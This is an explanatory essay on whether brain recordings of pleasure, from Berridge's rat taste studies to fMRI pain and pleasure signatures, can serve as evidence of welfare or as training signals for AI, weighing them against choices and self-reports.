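# Brain measures of pleasure as evidence of welfare and as training signals for AI

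## Choices, reports and brain activity as evidence of welfare

Brain measures of pleasure are recordings of brain activity that varies with how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. Some economists want to use them as evidence of welfare, alongside or in place of people's choices, the evidence economists normally use. Some engineers want to train AI systems on them, so that the systems learn which of their actions a person welcomes. Both proposals depend on what the recordings measure and how that relates to the person's welfare.

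Welfare, or well-being, is how good a person's life, or some part of it, is for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates "for that person" with a gift to a development charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it reaches, but may or may not be good for the giver.

### Choices and their gaps

Economists usually judge welfare from choices. If a commuter takes the train when she could have driven for the same money, the analyst concludes that the train is better for her. Choice-based welfare analysis applies this inference to policy. The analyst infers the preferences that would explain many observed choices, then uses them to estimate what people would gain or lose from a new tax or regulation. The method works without a definition of a good life, but it relies on several assumptions about the chooser. Roe and Haab (2009), in *Using Biomedical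 Technologies to Inform Economic Modeling*, write that it assumes her preferences are complete, coherent and stable, and that she has the information, ability and motivation to act on them.

In *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, the economist Douglas Bernheim (2008) describes two cases in which choice falls short as evidence of welfare. One is inconsistency. The same person picks A over B in one setting and B over A in another, though the settings differ only in ways that seem irrelevant, such as when the choice is made, how the information is presented, or which option is labelled the status quo. Bernheim and his coauthor Antonio Rangel still rely on choice in such cases. They count option x as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. This rule never produces circular rankings, but it ranks fewer pairs as reversals multiply, and it cannot rank A and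 B if the person sometimes chooses A and sometimes B when both are available.

The other gap concerns goods that people are never offered as a choice. A typical consumer never makes a decision that noticeably changes the likelihood of an oil spill, and no experimenter could practically give her one, so economists can't infer from her choices how much she values a clean coastline. Instead they use contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people, for instance, what they would pay to prevent a spill. Bernheim warns that the answers may be heavily biased because nobody actually has to pay, and that they also shift with the details of how the question is asked.

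### Asking people how they feel

An alternative is to ask people how happy they are, for example on a scale from one to seven. Bernheim objects that such a scale has no unit, so each respondent must decide what a four means. If a respondent uses four to mean "typical for me lately", her circumstances could improve every year while she kept answering four, and the survey would show no change.

In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues Wakker and Sarin are more hopeful, at least about ratings that people give while the feeling lasts. They compare pleasure with felt temperature. Both have a neutral point ("neither hot nor cold", "neither pleasant nor unpleasant"), which gives the scale a natural zero, and in both the relation between physical stimulus and reported intensity looks similar across people. They also cite a study of colonoscopy patients at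 a Toronto hospital. Most of the patients rated their own discomfort every 60 seconds, but for 53 of them an observer in the room estimated it instead. The average of the observer's peak and final estimates still correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later judgement of the procedure, which would be hard to explain if everyone used a private scale. But the study covered bodily pain over some minutes, and the observer could go by the patient's face and voice, so it lends less support to surveys about satisfaction with life as a whole.

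The same study suggests that people who look back on an episode leave out how long it lasted when they judge how bad it was. The procedures varied widely in length, with a mean of 23 minutes and a standard deviation of 13, yet length had almost no correlation (0.03) with the patients' overall evaluation afterwards. The average of the pain at the worst moment and at the end predicted that evaluation much better (0.67). A moment-to-moment record would not leave out duration, which is one reason to want an instrument that could produce one.

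### The hedonimeter, its eclipse and its return

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that continually registers the height of a person's pleasure and traces it as a curve. He took the person's happiness between times a and b to be the area between the curve and the zero line. In modern notation, this is the integral of u(t) from a to b, where u(t) is the reading at time t.

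Edgeworth took as his unit the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice. He argued that all such increments are equal, because if a person preferred one to another, the preferred one would have to contain more pleasure and would therefore consist of at least two increments. He did not claim this was a proof, and he conceded that "atoms of pleasure are not easy to distinguish and discern". To add up the happiness of different people, he also had to assume that a just noticeable increment has the same value whoever feels it. He specified that the machine should register pleasure "exactly according to the verdict of consciousness", apart from random error. The machine is therefore accurate only so far as it agrees with what the person feels. A brain scanner used for the same purpose would have to meet the same condition.

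According to Colander (2007), in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility*, Edgeworth hoped that new developments in "physio-psychology" would make utility measurable. William Stanley Jevons, whose theory of utility Edgeworth had built on, thought it "impossible to measure the feelings of the human heart", and Roe and Haab trace economists' decision to treat the mind as a black box to that doubt. Economists turned instead to revealed preference, in which they assume that a person chooses consistently and infer her preferences from her choices. These choices show only the order of her preferences. If she takes tea over coffee and coffee over water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe her choices as well as 300, 20 and 1 do. "Utility" came to mean a summary of behaviour rather than a sensation.

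Kahneman and colleagues identify two arguments that economists gave for dropping the older idea of utility as pleasure. The first was that nobody can observe or measure a private feeling. The second was that nobody needs to, because rational people who care about their pleasure will choose whatever gives them the most of it. In their 1997 paper, they dispute both arguments by giving the two meanings of utility separate names. Decision utility is the weight an option has in choice, which an observer infers from what a person chooses. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels while the person lives through it.

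The paper illustrates the difference between decision utility and experienced utility with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Their decision utility is equal, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

People without amnesia also choose like this. In an experiment that Kahneman and other colleagues published in 1993, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter let the water warm by one degree without telling them. The longer trial contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and some extra. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one. Of the 21 people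 whose pain had clearly eased towards the end, 17 chose it, compared with five of the other 11. In a repetition with 37 new participants, 65 per cent chose the longer trial. Participants apparently chose the trial they remembered as less unpleasant, although most could say correctly which had lasted longer.

This is good evidence that choice can fail to maximise the pleasantness of experience. It is unclear how far the result generalises, since the episodes were brief and the participants passive, as Kahneman and colleagues point out. A defender of choice could also reply that these people were mistaken about the facts, and would have chosen the shorter trial if they had been shown the two side by side. Their article offers some support for that reply, because people almost always prefer the shorter profile of discomfort when they compare the two directly on paper.

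Kahneman and colleagues also gave Edgeworth's area a formal basis, using three conditions: adding a neutral stretch of time leaves the total unchanged, raising pleasure at any instant never lowers the total, and replacing one stretch of an episode with a better one improves the whole. These conditions hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by the integral over time of v(u(t)), where v is a nondecreasing function with v(0) = 0. The order of the moments therefore makes no difference. Yet many people would rather have a life that starts badly and improves than one that declines, even with the same total. The theory can partly answer this objection, because any effect of earlier moments on later ones should already appear in how the later ones feel. That answer does not help if the shape of a life matters apart from how its moments feel.

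Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, considered basing the economic appraisal of policies on experienced utility. They reasoned that people forecast their own feelings badly, underestimating how much they will get used to a change and exaggerating the importance of whatever they happen to be thinking about. Choices based on such forecasts contain the same errors.

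None of this required brain scans, although the 1997 paper predicted that physiological measurements would one day supplement people's reports. Economists began using scans with the rise of neuroeconomics, the study of the brain processes behind economic decisions, in the early 2000s. Some neuroeconomists mainly hoped to predict behaviour better. In *Well-Being and Neuroeconomics*, Jamison (2008) also wanted to use brain data to judge welfare, as a complement to choices and surveys, while granting that "true utility" is ultimately subjective. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer criticised neuroeconomics in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Bernheim places himself between the two camps, and is much more sceptical of replacing choices with brain data than of using brain data to supplement them.

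### What the instruments record

Three methods of recording recur in this literature, all of them usable without surgery. Roe and Haab compare what each can resolve.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen levels, which change as active nerve cells use energy. It covers the whole brain at a resolution of a few millimetres and takes a reading every few seconds. Blood oxygen changes more slowly than the cells fire, so the readings are a noisy, indirect measure of their activity. The person also has to lie almost still in the scanner.

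Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, but it locates them only roughly and misses signals from structures beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The equipment is cheap and portable.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and measures blood oxygen from the light that returns. Its timing is similar to that of fMRI. Like EEG, it lets the wearer move fairly freely, measures only the cortex, and has trouble with fine detail there.

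The method that measures activity deepest in the brain is therefore the least suited to use in ordinary life. All three methods record blood oxygen or voltage, not pleasure itself, so researchers have to decide which patterns count as pleasure. Bernheim observes that they can do this only by finding activity that correlates with what people choose or with the pleasure they report. Even then, the activity may reflect the pull of a reward ("wanting") rather than the enjoyment of it ("liking").

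### What the evidence is for

If an accurate hedonimeter existed, whether it measured welfare would depend on what welfare is. Philosophers divide over that question along lines Derek Parfit drew in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls his three-way division the standard one, but argues for a more expansive taxonomy.

Hedonists hold that a person's welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If they are right, the hedonimeter would measure welfare itself. Desire theorists hold that what is best for someone is what would best fulfil her desires throughout her life. On their view, the reading matters only to the extent that she wants pleasure, and her informed choices seem to be more direct evidence. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the psychologist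 Martin Seligman's approach in this connection. He lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and a measure of pleasure would cover the first of these and perhaps little of the rest. Kahneman and colleagues offered their theory only for situations in which a separate value judgement has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion.

Engineers are interested in the same recordings as a possible training signal, which is the quantity that they adjust a learning system to increase or match. For a chess program, the signal might be the number of games won. Chatbots have no such score, so developers commonly use people's judgements instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the chatbot's answers or pick the better of two. Developers typically train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the chatbot so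 that its answers earn higher predicted scores. These ratings and picks are reports and choices, the same two kinds of evidence that economists use, so RLHF is open to some of the same errors.

An engineer who trains an AI system on brain recordings instead of clicks or ratings is making much the same substitution as a neuroeconomist who uses brain recordings instead of purchases to measure welfare. But the test of success differs, because a system can learn from any signal that varies reliably with what its makers want it to do, whether or not the signal measures pleasure. Even if the system learns to produce pleasure, that alone does not mean it has made anyone's life better.

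The remaining questions are whether brain measures can supplement the evidence from choices when choices conflict or are missing, whether they can replace that evidence, and whether they can be used to train AI.

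## Liking, wanting and learning signals in the brain

"Reward activity" in a brain recording can mean that a person is enjoying something, that she is drawn to it, or that her brain is revising what it expects. Bernheim's warning that a scan may measure how strongly a reward attracts someone instead of how much she enjoys it depends on this distinction. Much of the evidence for the distinction comes from experiments on rats by Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues.

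*Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) divides reward into liking, wanting and learning. Liking is the reaction to the pleasantness of a reward when it arrives. Wanting is the motivation to pursue a reward, triggered by the reward itself or by a cue for it. Learning covers the associations and predictions formed about the reward. In ordinary life the three occur together. A hungry person wants her lunch most before it comes, likes it while she eats, and learns about it throughout. A recording of her brain activity over lunch would mix all three, so experimenters have had to find ways to change one while measuring the others.

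### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

Measuring liking separately from wanting requires a reaction that does not depend on the animal's willingness to seek the reward. Berridge's laboratory uses facial reactions to taste. Researchers there run sugar water through a fine tube into a rat's mouth, film the animal from below and score its movements frame by frame. Sweet tastes cause rhythmic tongue movements, licks to the side and, if the taste is very good, paw licking, while bitter tastes cause gapes and head shakes. Human babies relax their faces and lick their lips at a sweet taste on their first day of life, and apes and monkeys make matching expressions.

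An animal's reactions to the same taste change with hunger, fullness and what it has learned to prefer or avoid, so they depend on more than the chemistry of the food. This makes them harder to dismiss as a reflex to sugar with no more bearing on pleasure than a knee jerk, although the basic circuit is in the brainstem.

Berridge and Kringelbach write 'liking' in quotation marks for the measurable reaction and without them for the conscious experience, because the reaction can occur without the feeling, even in people. Stimuli too brief or mild to notice can cause reactions that change a person's behavior even though the person reports no feeling. Berridge and Kringelbach think the reaction and the feeling usually occur together. Nobody can check whether they do so in rats, so strictly speaking the animal experiments are only about the reaction.

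### What dopamine changes and what it leaves alone

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that cells in the midbrain release into several other regions, including the nucleus accumbens. This small structure deep in the front of the brain is part of the ventral striatum. In 1980 the neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that sensory messages turn into felt pleasure at the junctions where cells release dopamine. He had given up the idea by the mid-1990s, but people still call dopamine a "pleasure chemical".

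Part of the evidence against the view that dopamine produces pleasure comes from studies that reduce or block it. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the relevant dopamine cells in rats, leaving about 1 per cent of the normal dopamine level, and the rats' facial liking reactions to sugar did not change. Drugs that block dopamine make rats seek food less and sometimes eat less, but they don't weaken these reactions either. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, also give sweet tastes normal ratings for pleasantness. When researchers suppressed dopamine in people who took cocaine, their ratings of wanting more fell but their ratings of pleasure did not.

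Raising dopamine increases wanting without increasing liking. Mutant mice with too much dopamine run harder for a sweet reward but don't like it more. In people, L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, does not raise ratings of pleasure. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine develop compulsions to gamble, shop or pursue a hobby, but Berridge and Kringelbach note that these patients typically do not report intense pleasure.

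Cocaine and amphetamine both raise dopamine, and people enjoy them. Berridge and Kringelbach offer two explanations of how this could happen without dopamine itself causing pleasure. One is that the drugs also trigger the release of the brain's own opioids, which act on the same receptors as morphine and may produce the pleasure. The other is that a surge of wanting makes everything around the user seem attractive, and the user mistakes this for pleasure.

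The second explanation makes the theory harder to refute. If people can confuse wanting with liking in themselves, a theorist can reclassify any report of pleasure that conflicts with the theory as misread desire. The explanation also complicates the hedonimeter, which Edgeworth wanted to agree with "the verdict of consciousness", because a researcher who calibrates a scanner on people's reports of pleasure may be calibrating it partly on desire.

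Some neuroscientists never accepted so sharp a separation between liking and wanting. Moccia, Mazza and colleagues (2018), in *The Experience of Pleasure*, describe the view that dopamine release causes a state of eager appetite that is itself positive, perhaps even pleasurable. The taste test cannot rule this out, because it records how an animal reacts to sugar on the tongue and would miss the pleasure of looking forward to something.

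### Small sites where opioids increase liking

To find what produces liking if dopamine does not, Berridge's group injected tiny amounts of drug at many points in the rat brain and mapped where the facial reactions changed. They found a "hotspot" of about one cubic millimetre, roughly a tenth of the accumbens, where opioid stimulation at least doubled the liking reactions to sugar. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports a threefold rise in the original mapping. In that mapping, liking increased in only one quadrant of the accumbens region under study, but injections anywhere in the region made the rats eat two to eight times as much as usual.

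In a "coldspot" further back, the same opioid drugs cut liking reactions to about half, but stimulating one type of opioid receptor still made the rats want food as strongly as it did in the hotspot. An observer who judged only by how much the rats ate would conclude that they were enjoying their food more than before.

The most recently mapped site is in the olfactory tubercle, a part of the ventral striatum that receives smell signals. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, injected an opioid drug near the midline in 13 rats, and liking reactions to a weak sugar solution rose to 173 per cent of the level after a dummy injection. In 12 rats with injections further to the side, the reactions fell to 61 per cent of that level. The drug produced no liking reactions before the sugar arrived, so it seems to amplify pleasure that something else has started.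 They tested only one dose of each drug, and the site's exact borders remain uncertain.

Berridge and Kringelbach estimate that a human hotspot would measure about a cubic centimetre if it scaled with brain size, which is large enough for fMRI to resolve. But fMRI measures blood oxygen, so it can't show which chemical is acting there. In the accumbens hotspot, dopamine makes a rat want food as effectively as opioids do, but it doesn't change how much the rat likes the food. More activity in a person's accumbens could therefore accompany more pleasure, or more desire without more pleasure.

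Injections that dampen cells towards the back of the same part of the accumbens also make rats fearful: they emit distress calls, try to escape and kick up bedding as they would at a snake. At many sites between the front and back, one of these drugs made rats eat when the room was dark and quiet, but act fearfully when it was bright and loud rock music was playing.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) also describes the circuitry for liking as small and easily disrupted, and the circuitry for wanting as large and robust. It suggests that this is one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. This difference is also a reason to expect that a crude measure of "reward activity" will detect wanting more readily than liking.

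### Electrodes that people and rats would not leave alone

If Berridge is right, the search for pleasure in the brain began with a misreading of this kind. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to send current through electrodes in their own brains. Hungry rats often ignored food to keep doing so. Olds wrote of "pleasure centers", but in his last publication, in 1977, he left open whether the stimulated sites had anything like pleasure in common.

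Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this in 1991 by stimulating rats through electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site for self-stimulation. While the current was on, the rats ate at least four times their normal amount. One explanation at the time was that the current made food taste better. But the rats' facial liking reactions to sugar did not increase, and some animals gaped and shook their heads as if it were bitter. The current might still have felt good in itself. Rats can't report what they feel, so Berridge and Kringelbach went back to the records of people with implanted electrodes.

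The best-known case is a patient called B-19, whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath treated in New Orleans around 1970. Heath was trying to cure the young man of depression and homosexuality, an experiment that the BBC's *The science of addiction* calls shameful. He gave the patient a button that controlled the current. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 pressed it about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath reported that the stimulation gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)".

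Berridge interprets the case differently. He told the BBC that the current made B-19 intensely aroused and left him with a compulsion to masturbate. A current that kept renewing an urge would explain the constant pressing at least as well as one that satisfied it. Heath himself reported in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

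The evidence for either reading is thin. A psychiatrist with a stake in the treatment described the pleasure, and scientists with a theory to support reinterpreted it decades later. B-19 may well have felt some pleasure along with the urge. The record does establish the 1,500 presses, and an economist who relied on choice alone would have to count each one as evidence that the patient was better off for it.

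### The prediction error

A learning signal is a different kind of quantity from either liking or wanting. The standard account comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program improves by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from each situation, or "state". After each step it computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

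Here r is the reward the program has just received, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means things went better than expected. The program adds a fraction of δ to its estimate for the present state, so a negative δ lowers the estimate.

Suppose a drink gives a reward of 1, no other reward follows, and γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. In the last row, a tone that cannot be predicted always comes before the drink.

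| Event | r | V(next state) | V(present state) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected drink | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Same drink, fully expected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected drink withheld | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Unexpected tone that promises the drink | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

In the second row the drinker gets her drink and the signal is zero. If she is as thirsty as before, the drink presumably still tastes good. In the last row she has had nothing to drink, and the signal is as high as it was for the surprise.

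The gap between pleasure and prediction error widens with repetition. If the learner corrects half of each error, the first drink gives an error of 1, the second 0.5, the third 0.25, and the tenth about 0.002. Across 100 drinks, the errors at the moment of drinking add up to almost exactly 2. If every drink was equally pleasant and each counts as 1, the pleasure adds up to 100. Edgeworth's area under the curve, computed from prediction errors at those moments, would therefore leave out nearly all the enjoyment of a person whose pleasures are regular and familiar.

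Dopamine cells behave much like δ. *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?* (Zhu, 2025), a theoretical student preprint, summarises the pattern that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described in 1997. An unpredicted reward sets off a brief burst of activity. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the burst comes at the cue, and the reward brings little or no response. If the predicted reward doesn't arrive, activity dips below its usual level.

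Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that this makes dopamine a teaching signal, because the experiments typically keep the animals in a constant state, such as mild thirst. When thirst does not vary, a cue that predicts more juice is also a cue the animal wants more, so researchers cannot tell whether the cells respond to the prediction or to the wanting. Studies that let hunger or thirst change have often found that dopamine-related activity changes too. Berridge and Kringelbach also cite evidence that some learning about rewards happens without dopamine. The dispute is still open, but it matters less for welfare than for neuroscience, since neither side thinks the signal measures how pleasant the drink is.

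### Blocking opioids in people

If opioids increase liking in people as they do in rats, a drug that blocks opioid receptors should make rewards less pleasant when they arrive. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, tested this with one such drug, naloxone. They scanned heterosexual men on two days about 48 hours apart, once on naloxone and once on saline, in random order, so that each man served as his own comparison. Of the 21 volunteers, 19 gave usable data.

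On each trial, a symbol showed the man whether he could win an erotic picture or money, and whether the prize was large or small. After a short wait, he had to press a button quickly when a white square appeared. The researchers arranged for him to succeed about two times in three. If he was fast enough, he saw the erotic picture or a picture of the money for a second and a half and rated his pleasure from 0 to 100. If he was too slow, he saw a scrambled image and rated his frustration. This design separates anticipation, when wanting should dominate, from delivery, when liking should dominate.

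Naloxone lowered the men's ratings of pleasure from the most explicit pictures. It also reduced activity in the ventral striatum, the amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex when the pictures appeared. The researchers found no such reduction while the men were waiting for an erotic picture, and no significant effect on brain activity when the reward was money. The men whose ratings fell most also tended to show the largest drops in hypothalamus activity.

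The findings fit the rat work well, but they are less secure than the paper's title suggests. According to its abstract, naloxone reduced pleasure from erotic pictures more than from symbols of money. In the pleasure ratings, that difference fell just short of statistical significance even on a one-sided test (p = 0.057). The difference was clearer in ratings of frustration after a miss (p = 0.009), but that frustration seems to depend on how much the man wanted the picture, so the clearest contrast in the ratings may partly reflect wanting. The study also found an effect at delivery and none in anticipation, but with 19 people this is weaker evidence than showing that the two phases differ. Buchel and colleagues mention an earlier study in which naloxone did not change the pleasure people felt when they merely looked at pictures, some of them erotic.

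A newer experiment with the money version of the task found even less. *Opioidergic modulation of monetary incentive delay fMRI responses* (Turton, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) analysed scans of 24 men who received naloxone, a placebo and, on two occasions, the opioid fentanyl. Fentanyl made the men feel high. It also increased activity while they waited, but mainly in areas of the cortex that handle vision, attention and preparation for movement. This increase occurred whether they stood to win or lose money. Fentanyl had no detectable effect on the striatum or on the response to the outcome. Naloxone had no detectable effect on activity during the wait or at the outcome.

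This is only weak evidence against the role of opioids in liking. Naloxone had no significant effect on brain responses to money in the Hamburg study either, and Turton and colleagues think that small sums on a screen may not engage the brain's opioids. They also gave far less naloxone, 0.4 milligrams, whereas the Hamburg study gave an initial dose of about 10 milligrams for a 70-kilogram man, followed by a continuous drip. Some comparisons included only 17 men. Because the analysis compares reward trials with neutral ones, any steady pleasure from fentanyl would cancel out.

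The result is more awkward for researchers who use this task to study pleasure. Turton and colleagues point out that activity at the outcome may reflect a prediction error or carry over from the anticipation just before it. If so, the outcome phase may involve little enjoyment, even though it is the part of the task that most resembles it.

### How often wanting and liking separate

Other recent work accepts the distinction between wanting and liking but disputes how widely it applies. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats wanting without liking as abnormal, often the result of drugs or disease that disturb the dopamine system. On this view, wanting normally works through the value of the reward. *Exploring wanting and liking during positive human-animal interactions* (2026) similarly notes that motivation can follow the pleasantness an animal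 expects based on past experience. Researchers also do not fully agree on whether the desire for opioid drugs depends on dopamine, according to *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026).

The experiments that most clearly separate wanting from liking rely on brain lesions, electrodes, mutations or drugs. They show that the two can diverge, but not how often they do in healthy people making everyday choices, such as what to eat. If they rarely diverge, choices and brain measures of wanting are both fair evidence of what people will enjoy. Economists worry about the exceptions, such as addiction, in which a measure of wanting would mislead in the same way as the choice itself.

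### Which signals could bear on felt pleasure

The better candidates are signals that change when the pleasure changes and everything else stays the same. Berridge and Kringelbach single out one from human brain scans, which is activity in the middle of the front part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. When people eat a lot of one food, its taste becomes less pleasant and this activity falls, even though the food is the same. Activity that only registered sweetness would not fall. The region also responds to music, sex and drugs.

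This region probably does not generate pleasure. In the 1950s, surgeons removed or disconnected much of the prefrontal lobe in thousands of patients, who seemed to keep most of their capacity for pleasure. The region's activity could still track pleasure without causing it, so it may still work as a measure. But the measure could fail in brains that have lost this region and still produce pleasure.

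A second candidate measure of pleasure is the brain's response to receiving a reward, if opioid blockade reduces that response along with reported pleasure, as in the Hamburg experiment. However, giving people an intravenous drug is not very practical. Brain activity while a person anticipates a reward is better evidence of wanting than of pleasure. A prediction error is only indirect evidence of pleasure, because it depends as much on what the person expected as on what she received.

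The same caution applies to the word "reward" in machine learning. If a programmer raises a chess program's reward for a win from 1 to 100, the best way to play remains the same, and nobody would infer that the program now enjoys winning a hundred times as much. Reward is in the equation because it affects later behaviour, and dopamine activity that tracked δ would have the same role in a brain. Zhu concludes that such internal signals, biological or artificial, are computational quantities, and that treating them as measures of welfare requires a separate argument about what welfare is. Calling them pleasure would first require evidence, which the equation doesn't provide, that something feels good when they rise. In people, reports can provide some of that evidence.

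## How accurately brain activity tracks felt pleasure and pain

To estimate feelings from brain scans, researchers scan volunteers during pleasant or painful experiences, ask them to rate how each one feels, and search for a pattern of activity that predicts the ratings. This pattern, called a neural signature, is a fixed set of weights on activity across the brain, used to predict ratings from new scans.

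### How researchers build a signature

In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015) built a signature for the unpleasant feelings that disturbing photographs cause. Volunteers lay in an fMRI scanner, looked at photographs and rated from 1 to 5 how negative they felt. The researchers combined each volunteer's scans that had the same rating into one brain map, so each person had up to five maps. A map has one number for each voxel, a block of brain a few millimetres wide.

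They then fitted a regression that predicts the rating from the voxels. A map has tens of thousands of voxels, far more than the study had volunteers, so an ordinary regression could match the ratings perfectly by fitting noise. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues compressed the voxels into a smaller number of components, each of which captures activity that tends to rise and fall together. They also applied a penalty, the lasso, that shrinks the components' coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The regression picks the coefficients β that make this sum as small as possible:

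Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + λ Σ |β|

A larger λ gives a heavier penalty and a simpler model. Because each component is a mixture of voxels, the researchers could convert the coefficients back into one weight per voxel.

A model can look accurate on the data that produced it and fail elsewhere. Chang and colleagues therefore used cross-validation. They fitted the model to 120 of their 121 volunteers, predicted the ratings of the one they had left out, and repeated this until they had left out everyone once. They also tested the signature on 61 people whose scans had played no part in the fitting. Applying it to a new scan takes one line of arithmetic:

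score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is the activity in a voxel and w is that voxel's weight.

The regression is fitted only to the ratings, so its score estimates what the person would report. If volunteers consistently misjudge a feeling, the weights will reproduce the mistake. The score also depends on how the question is worded. In *Functional brain reconfiguration during sustained pain*, two samples rated a long-lasting pain in the mouth and face. One group of 48 people rated how much they wanted to avoid the experience in future, and another group of 74 rated how intense the pain was. A model fitted to the avoidance ratings would measure something closer to motivation than to how bad the pain felt.

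### Pain and disturbing pictures

The best-known signature is the Neurologic Pain Signature, which Tor Wager and his colleagues published in 2013. They trained it on volunteers' ratings of heat on the skin, and in their tests it distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth more than 90% of the time. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* (Woo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) summarizes later experiments, which found that painful pressure and electric shocks also raise the signature's score. Harmless warmth, cues that warn of pain, reminders of social rejection, the sight of someone else in pain and disturbing pictures do not. Most of these would also provoke alarm or attention, so the signature is not simply a measure of either.

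The picture signature is similarly selective. In the test sample, it distinguished scans taken during the most disturbing pictures from those taken during the least disturbing with about 93.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers compared the two scans from the same person, the one taken during the most disturbing pictures always had the higher score. The signature also distinguished disturbing pictures from physical pain in about 93 per cent of cases. The pain signature's scores correlated at 0.91 with pain ratings, but at −0.35 with ratings of the pictures.

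These results are strongest for large differences between averages. It is easier to tell a mutilated body from a neutral scene than to rank two unpleasant scenes. Across the five rating levels, predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.92 in the test sample, but the typical error was about one point on a five-point scale. For single photographs, the correlation in the original sample was 0.66. In the test sample, the average scores for the 30 photographs correlated at 0.95 with their average ratings, but the correlation fell to 0.67 among the 15 negative photographs.

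Signatures this selective are poor general measures of how bad someone feels. The pain signature would miss the distress of a person looking at a horrifying picture, and the picture signature could miss the pain of a burn. In *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022) exposed volunteers to painful pressure, painful heat, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures, each at four intensities. They identified a pattern of brain activity common to all four types of stimulus, as well as patterns specific to each. A general measure of unpleasantness would have to rely on the common pattern.

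### Pleasure, reward and relief

Researchers have built fewer signatures for pleasant feelings, and have tested them on fewer people. *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain* (Kragel, Treadway and colleagues, 2023) pooled 28 studies with 494 participants. In ten of the studies, people listened to music, looked at food or erotic pictures, saw cues for money, or experienced something socially rewarding. The other 18 involved experiences that were emotionally striking but not pleasant. The researchers trained a model to tell the pleasant states from the rest, using only brain regions they had reason to link to pleasure or reward.

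They then applied it to data from new studies. Among 13 people who drank a pleasant drink and a neutral one, the model scored the pleasant drink higher in an estimated 80 per cent of comparisons, with a confidence interval from 62 to 97 per cent. Among 24 people who picked either funny or descriptive captions for cartoons, it scored the funny captions higher in an estimated 82 per cent. Naloxone, the opioid blocker from the Hamburg experiment, reduced the signature's response, as expected from the rat studies. These results are encouraging, but the drink result did not quite reach statistical significance.

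Kragel and colleagues also wanted to show that the signature tracks pleasure rather than the value of a reward. They used two money tasks as a comparison. Winning a few dollars in a scanner had made little difference to how much pleasure people felt, so the researchers expected the signature to distinguish the conditions in these tasks less well. The comparison is awkward because cues for money were one of the five kinds of pleasure on which they had trained the signature.

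Other signatures deliberately use money. *A multivariate brain signature for reward* (2023) describes one that separates rewarding from negative feedback with 92 per cent accuracy. Its score did not change with how disgusting a stimulus was, which suggests that it isn't just a measure of emotional intensity. But the score rose when people looked at faces with either positive or negative expressions, and the researchers suggest that in this case it may relate to information seeking. *A randomized proof-of-mechanism trial of TNF antagonism for motivational anhedonia* reports that a signature trained on monetary wins and losses also distinguishes valuable from less valuable offers while people are still choosing. The difference was large, at about one standard deviation, so the score probably includes a good deal of wanting.

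*Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling* (Willems, Van Oudenhove and Vervliet, 2025) studied the pleasure of relief. The researchers told 31 volunteers how likely an electric shock was and how strong it would be, then usually withheld it and asked how pleasant the relief felt. The volunteers reported more relief when the shock had been more likely or would have been stronger, so in this respect relief behaves like a prediction error.

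The researchers fitted a whole-brain signature to the relief ratings. Predicted and reported relief correlated at only 0.28 across trials, and none of the reward regions they had selected in advance contributed significantly. They have not yet tested the signature on new people.

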